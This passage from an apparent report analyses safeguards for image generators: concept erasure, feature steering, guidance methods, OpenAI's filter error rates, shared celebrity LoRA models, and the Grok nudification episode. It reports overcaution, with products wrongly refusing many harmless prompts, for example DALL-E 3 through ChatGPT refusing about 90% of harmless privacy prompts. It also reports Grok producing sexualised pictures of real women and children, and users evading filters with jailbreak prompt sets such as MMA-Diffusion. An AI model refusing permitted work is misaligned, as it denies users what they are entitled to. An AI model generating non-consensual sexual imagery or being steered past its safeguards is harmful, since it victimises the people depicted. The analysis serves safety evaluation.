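|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 56% | 44% |
| UCE | 94% | 39% | 35% |
| SalUn | 87% | 96% | 100% |

ESD and UCE removed the object most thoroughly, but they badly damaged the model's ability to draw other things. SalUn removed the object slightly less thoroughly and preserved nearly everything else, so removal need not cause that much damage. However, the benchmark tests only the concepts on its list, and a public image generator has to handle far more than 20 objects.

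The figures for harmful output are less consistent. Two 2026 papers tested ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with MMA-Diffusion, a set of prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards. In both, the unmodified model produced nudity for about 96% of the prompts. After ESD changed the model's weights, *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reported nudity in 63% of the pictures, while *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) reported it in 13%. The papers may have used different versions of ESD or different detection thresholds. An analyst who took either figure as the method's failure rate could be wrong by a factor of about five.

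Researchers often measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones; lower is better. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, ESD raised the FID from 25.0 to 27.4 on ordinary captions. RECE, another method that changes the weights, raised it to 33.9.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for safer pictures. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) used both harmful and harmless prompts in *SafeDiffusion-R1* so that the model could still draw ordinary things after training. They report reducing inappropriate content to 18.07%, with improvements in seven categories of harm outside the training prompts. The method therefore depends less on a list of forbidden words, but a substantial amount of inappropriate content remains.

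Removing a word does not necessarily remove everything the word covers. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that could still draw a "red car" after developers had removed "car". Removing "red car" instead made the model worse at drawing a red bus. In another case, removing "couch" caused the blue requested for the couch to appear on a potted plant. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) adds that text-based methods remain tied to the prompts used for the removal. Example pictures can help cover the wider concept, but the model may then also lose unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

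If a provider removed the mayor's name, a user might still get her face by describing her. Users can also sometimes recover a concept that developers have removed.

### Turning down a feature

The numbers inside an image model mix different concepts together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to convert these numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a horse.

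To remove horses, researchers first run the model on prompts with and without horses and find the features that are much more active when the prompt includes a horse. While the model generates a new picture, they reduce these features or reverse their effect. They then convert the features back into the model's internal values and let it continue generating. The image model's weights don't change, so a provider can switch the intervention off.

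Cassano and colleagues found that such features were good at locating an object but often bad at removing it. They tested four systems of this kind and checked the pictures for visible damage, such as grey patches, using a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The model detected damage in 43% to 61% of the pictures, compared with 1% or 2% without intervention. The true rates may be higher, because in a sample of steered pictures from one system, people saw damage in 91% and the vision-language model detected it in only 40%. The researchers attribute the damage to internal numbers far outside the image model's normal range.

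Their alternative uses the features only to find the horse. The program marks the parts of the unfinished picture where a horse feature is unusually active, along with the neighbouring parts. It then replaces the numbers there with numbers from elsewhere in the same picture, such as the field behind the horse. This reduced visible damage to between 8% and 23%. In the best case, the classifier failed to recognise the removed object in 94% of pictures and still recognised about 96% of the other objects and of the styles. That is only slightly better overall than SalUn, which changes the weights and needs no readable features. On a fourth system, based on the newer SDXL Turbo, the pictures were much cleaner, but the unwanted object disappeared in only 14% of them.

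Both ways of using the features worked well against nudity. In 4,703 pictures, the unmodified model produced 743 detectable exposed body parts. One steering method reduced this to 18, and the replacement method to 21.

### Suppressing one person's face

Shivam and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for a task closer to the mayor's case, which is to stop a model from drawing a named person without affecting similar people. Their autoencoder works on the part of the model that reads the prompt. They compare prompts that name the person with prompts that don't, and calculate a direction in the list of features that separates the two. For each piece of a new prompt, the program measures how far its features z lie along this direction d, starting from the average μ of the other prompts:

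a = max((z − μ) · d, 0)

It then subtracts up to that amount:

new z = z − s × a × d

The strength s ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the measurement a is 5 for the mayor's name and 0.5 for another politician's. When s is 1, the program subtracts 5 for the mayor and 0.5 for the other politician. A simpler method that subtracted 5 from both would change the result for the other politician far more than necessary.

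The researchers tested this on eight celebrities, each with four similar people as neighbours. They compared faces before and after the intervention, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. The scores averaged 0.16 for the suppressed celebrities and 0.76 for the neighbours. These averages exclude faces that the program could not detect, including about a fifth of those it looked for in the suppressed celebrities' pictures. The comparison also used the model's own earlier pictures, not real photographs, and the model had never drawn some of these people consistently.

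Ordinary pictures changed little, with the FID rising from 15.7 to 16.1 on 10,000 captions. The same method also reduced nudity from 17.8% to 0.5% on a standard set of prompts, and from 96% to 17% on MMA-Diffusion.

The method also responds to some descriptions that omit the name. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that Elon Musk's name did. This might help against a user who describes the mayor, although a model will have learned much less about her than about Musk. If the model can't draw her from her name, a forger will probably upload a photograph. A method that edits only the prompt's representation would not remove her face from the photograph.

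The autoencoder's readable features made the intervention more selective, but Shivam and colleagues could suppress a face without them. Applying the same calculation directly to the model's ordinary, unreadable numbers suppressed the target slightly better but changed the neighbours' faces more.

### Correcting the picture while it forms

A third approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers the picture during generation. At each step, a diffusion model normally predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third prediction based on a description of unsafe material, and steers the picture away from that material.

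This can also steer the picture away from things the user legitimately asked for. In a painting of bathers by a river, the direction that leads to nudity may overlap with the one that leads to people in water. *Decoupled Safety Control* adds a program that sets the correction to the picture at every step.

The program compares the model's predictions to find one direction that leads towards unsafe content and another that preserves the rest of the request. It then checks how well each possible correction targets the unsafe content, how compatible it is with the rest of the request, and how far the two overlap. If a correction passes these checks, the program applies it in full or in a balanced form. Otherwise it leaves the original safeguard unchanged.

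For a balanced correction, the program removes some of the part that would affect the rest of the request. If v is the proposed correction and h is the direction to preserve, it uses

u = v − γ × ((v · h) / (h · h)) × h

where γ is between 0 and 1 and increases with the overlap. Suppose v is (3, 4) and h is (1, 0), so that the first number affects the river scene and the second affects only nudity. With γ = 1, the correction becomes (0, 4), which still acts on the nudity and leaves the river alone. The program begins to fade out its corrections when generation is 72% complete.

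The researchers added this to SLD and to SAFREE, a method that moves the prompt's numerical representation away from unsafe meanings. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity on two sets of difficult prompts, and how good its pictures were for ordinary captions. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt (higher is better).

| Method | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell prompts | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion prompts | FID | CLIP score |
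|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80% | 96% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| SLD | 48% | 88% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD with added control | 9% | 17% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| SAFREE | 28% | 60% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE with added control | 3% | 17% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

Adding the control to SAFREE reduced nudity and improved the FID, but the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well and each took about 0.16 seconds longer to make. Five doctoral students who didn't know which method had made each picture judged 13% of the MMA-Diffusion results unsafe, close to the 17% from automatic evaluation. The method also worked on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where it reduced nudity on the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 28% with SAFREE alone to 4%.

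The researchers also tested seven kinds of harmful content, including hate, self-harm and violence. The average probability of inappropriate content fell from 22% without a safeguard to 9% with SAFREE and the added control. Violence remained the most common, at 15%. Deception was not one of the seven categories. The researchers measured the effect on harmless requests only through overall quality and fit to the prompt, so the study can't show whether particular neighbouring concepts suffered, as the red bus did.

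### Which hazards come under control

These methods most improve the action condition of the working test for controllability. A provider has several ways to suppress nudity, a famous face or an artist's style before the user receives a picture. Sparse autoencoders and guidance also improve feedback, because a program can detect some kinds of content while the model is still generating the picture. The methods improve understanding less, because researchers can identify a feature for horses or a direction for one celebrity but still can't explain most of what the model does.

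The methods suit hazards that a developer can name in advance and that are visible in the picture. Nudity is the best example, but even with guidance it still appears in 13% of pictures from difficult prompts, which is too many for a provider to rely on guidance alone. For the forged picture of the mayor, a provider could suppress her face if the model can reproduce it, but this would also stop a satirist from depicting her. Suppression would do less to prevent an accidental likeness in the filmmaker's picture of a fictional mayor, because his prompt neither names nor describes her.

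The picture of a crowd outside a bank is harder to control, because removing crowds or banks from the model would make the tool useless to the illustrator. A provider could suppress the names and logos of real banks, which would barely affect her work and would make a forgery less convincing. But a forger could add a logo afterwards with ordinary editing software.

If a model has learned to associate a nationality with violence, a developer can't reasonably remove the nationality from the model, and removing all violence would restrict many legitimate pictures. The developer would have to weaken the association itself, which these experiments did not test.

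Developers can therefore suppress particular concepts without understanding the whole model, so the claim that nobody can control what a model has learned is too strong. But an analyst who counts these methods as controls has to include in the analysis the team that applies them and, for steering and guidance, the service that runs them with every request.

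## How much control do filters and other product safeguards give?

A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can also check what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI publishes the failure rates of its checks in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases. Academic researchers have tested several companies' products from outside.

### From two filters to a chain of checks

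In 2023, Rismani and colleagues assumed a product with two filters, both for adult content. OpenAI's newer products have more controllers, which also check for violence, hate, extremism, self-harm and other disallowed material. The table combines safeguards from OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o image generation and its September 2026 card for Images 2.5.

| Safeguard | What it examines | What it can do |
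|---|---|---|
| Chat model or policy check | The user's request | Refuse before the request reaches the generator |
| Input monitor | Text and uploaded pictures, separately and together | Stop generation |
| Output monitor | The finished picture | Withhold it |
| Matching of known abuse images | Uploads | Reject the upload, report it and ban the account |
| Later review | Past conversations, for signs of biological misuse | Suspend the account |

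OpenAI compares digital fingerprints of files with a library of known images of child sexual abuse, and uses a separate classifier to look for new ones. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from Runway, another developer of generative tools, describes similar scans and a permanent ban for offenders.

Suppose someone uses the upload feature, which the 2023 product lacked, to submit a press photograph of the mayor and asks the tool to put an envelope of cash in her hand. The photograph is harmless on its own, and the request would be too if it were about a cartoon character, so OpenAI analyses uploads and prompts together. Unlike some text prompts, the upload also shows the provider that the person could be real, even if the safety model was not trained on pictures of her.

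When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation, it did not let users edit realistic pictures of children. It had tried to stop its DALL·E models from generating any pictures of adult public figures. It allowed them in GPT-4o, but tried to block material such as erotic or hateful pictures. Public figures could also opt out, which gives the mayor a control action of her own, provided she knows about it and the system can recognise her. OpenAI acknowledged that some users might bully people in ways only the victim would notice, and asked people to report abuse through its help centre.

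Filters judge one request at a time, but a provider that reviews accounts can react to a pattern across requests. In the earlier invented example, each of the forger's attempts had a 2% chance of success, so he had a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If the provider suspended him after five attempts, that chance would fall to about 10%, unless he opened another account. OpenAI describes suspensions for biological misuse and bans for uploading known abuse images, but its image cards don't describe a similar rule for forgeries.

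The biological review exists because image generators can now draw detailed diagrams with a lot of text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes how the company tried to make the model produce pictures that would help a novice create dangerous substances such as toxins. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then wrote a biological safety policy for images and applied it to all inputs and outputs. Rismani and colleagues' image case includes no safety-critical losses, but an analyst of this product would have to add loss of life.

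### What a threshold decides

As fractions, the two error rates from the invented example are:

false-negative rate = harmful items let through / all harmful items

false-positive rate = harmless items blocked / all harmless items

Many classifiers calculate a score, then flag the content if the score reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that returns a score for each category of harm as well as a yes-or-no flag.

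Suppose a classifier that detects photographs of children gives a photograph of a 17-year-old a score of 0.55 and one of a 22-year-old 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, and a threshold of 0.7 flags neither. No threshold flags only the 17-year-old, because the adult has the higher score. Moving the threshold only changes which errors the filter makes. To miss fewer children and also flag fewer adults, developers need a classifier that more reliably scores children above adults.

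OpenAI used a classifier to enforce its ban on editing photographs of children, and tuned it to treat borderline cases as children. It then tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 pictures, including 1,113 realistic pictures of children. The classifier recognised 97% of these and missed about 33, a false-negative rate of 3%. Only 80% of the pictures it labelled as realistic children belonged in that category, which implies about 270 false alarms among some 2,900 other pictures, a false-positive rate of roughly 9%. The classifier could therefore stop a young-looking adult from editing her own portrait.

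False alarms make up a larger share of the blocks when the thing a filter looks for is rare. More than a quarter of the test pictures showed realistic children. If only 50 of every 1,000 uploads did, and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would correctly flag about 49 pictures and wrongly flag about 89, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

### What the chat model adds

OpenAI's March 2025 addendum compares prompt and output blocking alone with the same blocking plus refusals by the chat model. It does not compare the product with and without safeguards, so it shows only what the refusals add.

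OpenAI ran the tests itself on three sets of prompts: prompts from outside testers it had asked to get around the safeguards, synthetic conversations, and prompts meant to reflect real use. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error percentages.

| Prompts | Unsafe output, blocking only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Wrongful refusal, blocking only | Wrongful refusal, with chat refusals |
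|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model reduced unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points but increased wrongful refusals by 8.5. The tradeoff was sharpest for violent, abusive or hateful pictures, where unsafe output fell from 8.6% to 4.8% while wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in fiction, so the wrongful refusals could include a filmmaker's request for a picture of a wounded soldier.

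The chat model made little difference in the real-world scenarios, where wrongful refusals were rare. The higher rate of unsafe output in that row, 6.8%, is puzzling. OpenAI describes the prompts as representative of actual use, but it also drew them from different safety categories, so this figure is unlikely to be the share of all pictures that break its rules.

### How often two checks miss the same picture

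The Images 2.0 card contains enough detail to check whether two real filters miss the same cases, as the filters did in one version of the invented example.

OpenAI generated pictures from prompts it had written, which were meant to produce forbidden content across its safety categories. An automated grader judged each picture 10 times to reach a consensus on whether it broke the rules. OpenAI then recorded which pictures the prompt check and the image check would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can use tools before making the picture.

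| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

If the two checks made their errors independently in standard mode, they would both miss

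0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029

or about 20 of the 685 pictures. They missed 27, so they shared some blind spots, but far fewer than in the worst invented case. In thinking mode, independent errors would produce 56 misses, and the actual number was 58. The prompt check therefore adds real protection. It caught 60 pictures in standard mode and 49 in thinking mode that the image check had missed.

The checks missed a much larger share of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode than in standard mode, but the share of all outputs that were safe or blocked was almost the same (99.2% and 99.1%). The totals were close because OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The forbidden pictures that remained may also have been harder to recognise. The totals alone do not show that thinking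 mode relied more on the model and standard mode more on the filters.

These figures also depend on the grader, because OpenAI counted a forbidden picture as safe if the grader overlooked it, even if both checks had missed it too.

### Why successive scores don't show a trend

OpenAI again tested Images 2.5 with its own deliberately difficult prompts. The share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture the safeguards would not have blocked was 1.09% for Sunburst, the more detailed version, and 1.41% for Flare, the faster one.

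Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for Images 2.6. On 3,077 difficult prompts, the rates were 1.72% for Sunburst and 2.14% for Flare.

Each time OpenAI compared a new version with the previous one in the same test, it found no statistically significant difference in the overall rate of unsafe pictures getting through. The published rates for the standard or more detailed versions rise from 0.87% for Images 2.0 to 1.09% and then 1.72%, but this doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards got worse. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again for the Images 2.5 card, that version's rate was 1.64%, almost twice the earlier figure. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards could have changed between the tests.

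These rates also aren't enough to calculate how many harmful pictures reach users. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't give the share of real requests that are harmful, and OpenAI warns that the test prompts do not represent ordinary use. If one in 10,000 of the 4 billion images a week came from a request like those in the test, and the 1.72% rate still applied, the safeguards would miss 6,880 pictures a week. If it were one in a million, they would miss 69.

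The results by category are more useful for a hazard analysis. When OpenAI tested Sunburst with prompts for sexual material, 10.4% produced a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% produced an unsafe picture that got through. For prompts about violent or nonviolent wrongdoing, the figures were 86.9%, 10.2% and 2.86%. If every block was justified, the safeguards missed fewer than 1% of the unsafe sexual pictures but about 22% of the unsafe pictures about wrongdoing. One likely reason is that nudity is visible, whereas a picture about wrongdoing can look ordinary. The 22% figure is much less certain, because the percentages for wrongdoing fit a sample of 245 prompts with only seven misses.

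The forged picture of the mayor would probably belong to the "other" category, which includes compromising fabrications about real people. Sunburst's rate there was 1.64%, but the category also covers religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards, so the rate doesn't measure how often forgeries of local politicians get through.

Images 2.6 introduced animated pictures, which are harder to check. According to Arab 48, OpenAI warned that the movement or order of frames can create a violation even if every frame is acceptable. For example, one harmless frame could show another person holding an envelope while the mayor's hand is empty, and the next could show the envelope in the mayor's hand. OpenAI added controls for animations, some stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledged that violations involving movement are still hard to detect.

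### Testing models and filters from outside

In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested publicly available models instead of hosted products. Their results give an idea of how many unsafe pictures a company's filters may have to catch. They used 1,787 prompts likely to produce toxic pictures (including sexual, hateful, violent and disturbing material) and 646 about privacy, which covered public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. They judged the results with ImageGuard, a classifier they had trained on pictures that people had labelled.

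SDXL, the safest model in both groups of diffusion models, produced safe pictures for 83% of the toxicity prompts and 67% of the privacy prompts. The more recent Stable Diffusion 3 medium did so for 60% and 34%. A provider that replaced its generator with a newer one could therefore need stronger filters. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's 99%, because the prompts and judges differed and OpenAI counted a picture as safe if its safeguards blocked it.

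The privacy result also depends on which rules are used. In 2025 OpenAI allowed many pictures of adult public figures, while T2ISafety treated public figures as a privacy risk. A picture that OpenAI allowed could therefore count as a privacy violation under T2ISafety.

Li and colleagues also tested classifiers that flag harmful pictures. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful pictures that are flagged). One classifier scored 0.94 on its own developers' dataset but only 0.50 on another mixture of real and generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's filter scored between 0.26 and 0.36 on three datasets, although these included kinds of harm that it may never have been meant to detect.

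A provider can't assume that a filter that works well on its own test pictures will work on unfamiliar ones. ImageGuard, for example, scored 0.78 for toxicity and 0.88 for privacy on the researchers' own data, but about 0.7 on each of three outside datasets. Li and colleagues also note that determined users can evade filters.

### Refusing harmless requests

Each wrongful refusal leads to a hazard already on Rismani and colleagues' list, "System cannot generate an image".

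*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for wrongful refusals with requests that sound dangerous but aren't. One request was for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL-E 3 refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted.

The researchers used a language model to write most of these prompts by adapting existing chatbot prompts. The same model then removed prompts it judged harmful. People checked a sample and agreed with at least 92% of its "harmless" labels in each category. The researchers then kept only the prompts that another model often refused. This left 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, from which they drew 200 per category for the main test. They also made 1,785 harmful prompts for comparison.

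In the two privacy categories, the refusal rates for harmless prompts varied enormously.

| Product | Prompts about individuals' privacy | Prompts about public or organisational privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 36% | 17.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 7.5% | 22% |
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 88% | 91% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 14.5% | 3% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an added image filter refused almost none of the harmless prompts in any category. The researchers chose prompts likely to trigger refusals, so these percentages don't estimate refusal rates in everyday use. The products tested are also older than OpenAI's current ones.

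The two DALL-E rows matter most for the choice of system boundary. Both products used DALL-E 3, but ChatGPT refused individual-privacy prompts almost 12 times as often. An analyst who drew the boundary around the image model could not explain this difference, because it came from the product around the model. The chat model may have caused it, but it could have been reacting to an instruction the researchers added to stop DALL-E 3 from rewriting their prompts.

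Across products and types of harm, safer responses to harmful prompts went with more refusals of harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly). Because this correlation compares different products and kinds of prompt, it does not prove that a company must increase one error to reduce the other. A company might reduce both by improving its classifier.

The researchers tried rewording prompts so that products would accept them. This reduced refusals but often changed what the user had asked for. The filmmaker might then get a picture of a resting soldier instead of a wounded one. This would replace one hazard on the list, "cannot generate an image", with another, a picture that does not match the prompt.

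Some harmless requests fail even though the filter works correctly. In March 2025 OpenAI chose to refuse pictures in the style of a living artist. An illustrator who wanted to parody a famous colleague would lose some creative freedom under that policy. A more accurate filter would enforce the policy more consistently, so restoring that freedom requires changing the policy.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also cite reports that Google's Gemini rejected requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups. A provider that measured only its average refusal rate could miss this difference.

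### Finding the errors and correcting them

A filter needs someone who decides what it should catch, learns about its errors and can change it. In Rismani and colleagues' diagram, the feedback to the product team was missing.

OpenAI describes some of this feedback. It retrains its safety model on problems it has collected, monitors use in real time and afterwards, and has begun to judge the safeguards by harmful outcomes instead of matches with a list of forbidden topics. It also has tools that help determine whether its products made a given picture. If the mayor reported the forgery, OpenAI's staff could try to confirm where it came from, then examine why the checks had missed it.

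Without such a report, the provider may not notice the miss. It has a record of every request it blocks and can ask a person to review a sample for wrongful refusals. But a forgery that gets past every check looks like any other successful request, so to find one the provider has to review accepted pictures as well, and forgeries may be extremely rare among them.

Users are best placed to report wrongful refusals, though many may not bother. They have little reason to report a forgery they wanted, so the person best placed to report one is often somebody who has no account.

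Companies that buy filters can have even less information. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, safety engineers choosing a classifier to detect child-abuse images typically can't find out how often it misses AI-generated material or how its performance varies with skin tone.

OpenAI also now publishes less about wrongful refusals. Its March 2025 addendum gives figures for both kinds of error, while its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give only the rate of harmful pictures that get through. The Images 2.5 card does show that the product made safe pictures for 77% of the difficult prompts. But those prompts were meant to produce forbidden material, so the figure doesn't measure how often the product refuses an illustrator's ordinary request.

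Staff who know about an error still need the authority to correct it. OpenAI's image cards describe what the filters do but not who sets their thresholds, how quickly those people act on a report, or whether they can delay a release. Outsiders can use the published figures to judge parts of the feedback and action conditions for a controllable hazard, but they have almost no evidence about whether corrections arrive in time.

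## Who can control the hazard after the developer hands the generator on?

A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can correct a filter as soon as it learns of an error. It gives up much of that control if it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it without the company. Control passes to the websites that host the files, the people who adapt the model and the people who use it. If a company builds a generator into a social network where users make and publish a picture in one step, it keeps nearly every means of control but has very little time to use them.

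### Teaching a downloaded model a new face

Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and Flux, from Black Forest Labs, are two of the most popular families of image models with downloadable weights. When someone runs one of these models at home, its developer doesn't see the prompts or the resulting images and has no account to suspend.

Users can also train the model further. Retraining all the weights takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If W is one of the model's grids of numbers, the adapted model uses

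W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller grids. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, they contain 16,000 numbers between them. Training changes only those 16,000, and the person who trained them can share them as a small file for use with the same model.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined how people share models adapted to generate images of real individuals. Many creators said they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person. One video tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 GB of graphics memory. A forger could collect 20 photographs of a small-town mayor from her council's website and train an add-on that generates images of her, even if the original developer had tried to remove her face from the weights.

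### 34,439 models of "celebrities"

The researchers began with Civitai, a website where people share adapted image models. They collected the records of every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", because they had found that these models were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded almost 2,400. Four-fifths of all the models were LoRA add-ons.

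Not everyone depicted was famous. More than 1,000 of the models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

It is harder to tell what people did with the models. The researchers made no pictures with them, for ethical reasons, and nobody can count the pictures that users make at home. One download might lead to thousands of pictures or to none. The researchers looked for signs of sexual intent in the tags and descriptions. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the models, but "nude" on only 0.2%. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so creators had a reason to leave such words out, and the tags may understate how many models were meant for sexual pictures.

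In the second part of the study, the researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger website that hosts AI models of all kinds. They labelled each model that seemed intended to depict an identifiable person.

| Family | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

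About 96% of the labelled models depicted women. The share was much higher on Civitai for both families, which suggests that the host makes a difference. But the Civitai sample was limited to LoRA add-ons, which people often use to add a face, while the Hugging Face sample included other kinds of model.

### What the hosts could have done

Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. The researchers found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined there, so nearly 200 models probably broke this rule. People could report these models, but the site seemed to act only after receiving a report.

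Civitai's rules restricted the pictures on the site, including the samples that advertise a model, but did not clearly prohibit models made of real people without their consent. So a creator could upload a model that produces nude pictures of an actress, as long as the sample pictures showed her dressed.

Civitai enforced another of its rules well. It banned realistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models made for that purpose. The company also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material. A host can therefore screen uploads when it decides to, and titles help because creators usually include the person's name. Civitai mostly did not try to block models of adults.

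The uploads came from a fairly small group. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, 1,397 had uploaded just one. The other 1,407 had uploaded 33,042 models, or 96% of the total, and one person had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active creators and asking for evidence of consent. Stopping payments to creators would probably have done little, because tips for these models totaled only about $1,500.

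In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. The ban closed that site to new uploads of these models, but no host can delete copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere. A host therefore has its best chance to prevent the hazard from such a model before anyone downloads it.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. It has its own account on Musk's social network, X. Seck and Maier (2026) report in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that its picture-editing feature arrived there in late December 2025. Users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask in a sentence for changes to it, and the results appeared directly on X.

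The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the surge in sexual pictures began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. The article cites the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days, or at least 200,000 a day on average.

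Other estimates cover different periods and people. *«Έκρηξη» σεξουαλικών deepfakes από το Grok φέρνει νέα έρευνα της ΕΕ*, a reporter.gr article relaying a Politico story, cites civil-society groups' estimate of up to 3 million non-consensual sexual pictures in 11 days, about 20,000 of them related to child sexual abuse. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number involving children at 23,000 or more. These figures all come from outside the company, and an outsider usually can't tell from a picture whether an adult agreed to it. The label "non-consensual" therefore rests partly on assumption for pictures of adults, though consent is irrelevant for pictures of children.

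X and xAI tightened the controls in stages.

| When | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of January 2026 | X removed the media tab from Grok's account | Everyone could still make and post the pictures |
| 8 January | X limited the feature to paying subscribers | Subscribers could still make and post them |
| Later in January | X stopped all users from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and xAI restricted the separate Grok service | Some users got round the restrictions |
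| By October 2026 | SpaceXAI stopped people at UK internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic pictures with the separate service | People elsewhere did not come under this restriction |

Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* lists the removal of the tab as the earliest step. *Europe opens major probe into Elon Musk's X* (Kolirin, 2026) gives the order of the next two. Charging for the feature may have reduced the number of pictures and made abusers easier to identify, but it also meant the company was selling access to the tool.

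After the January block, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented (*UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. SpaceX, which by then owned Grok, put the related legal risks at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock-market launch.

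### The investigations

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission had just ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

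Neither regulator has announced a decision on Grok. In October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had met its duties. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will send X a provisional view and consider its response before making a final decision. The Commission's investigation was still unresolved in early December, when Vergnolle called it a stress test for the DSA. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It did not rule out temporary measures such as closing the chatbot, but an official told journalists that the threshold for these was very high.

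### Who could have acted, and when

| Moment | Possible controller | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | xAI and X | Test the feature on photographs of real people, and delay it if it undresses them |
| When a request arrives | xAI | Refuse to make the change |
| When the picture is ready | xAI and X | Withhold it, or at least keep it from appearing in public |
| After publication | X | Remove the picture and suspend the user |
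| After publication | The person in the picture | Report it |
| While the abuse continues | App stores and regulators | Threaten to remove the app, or require changes |

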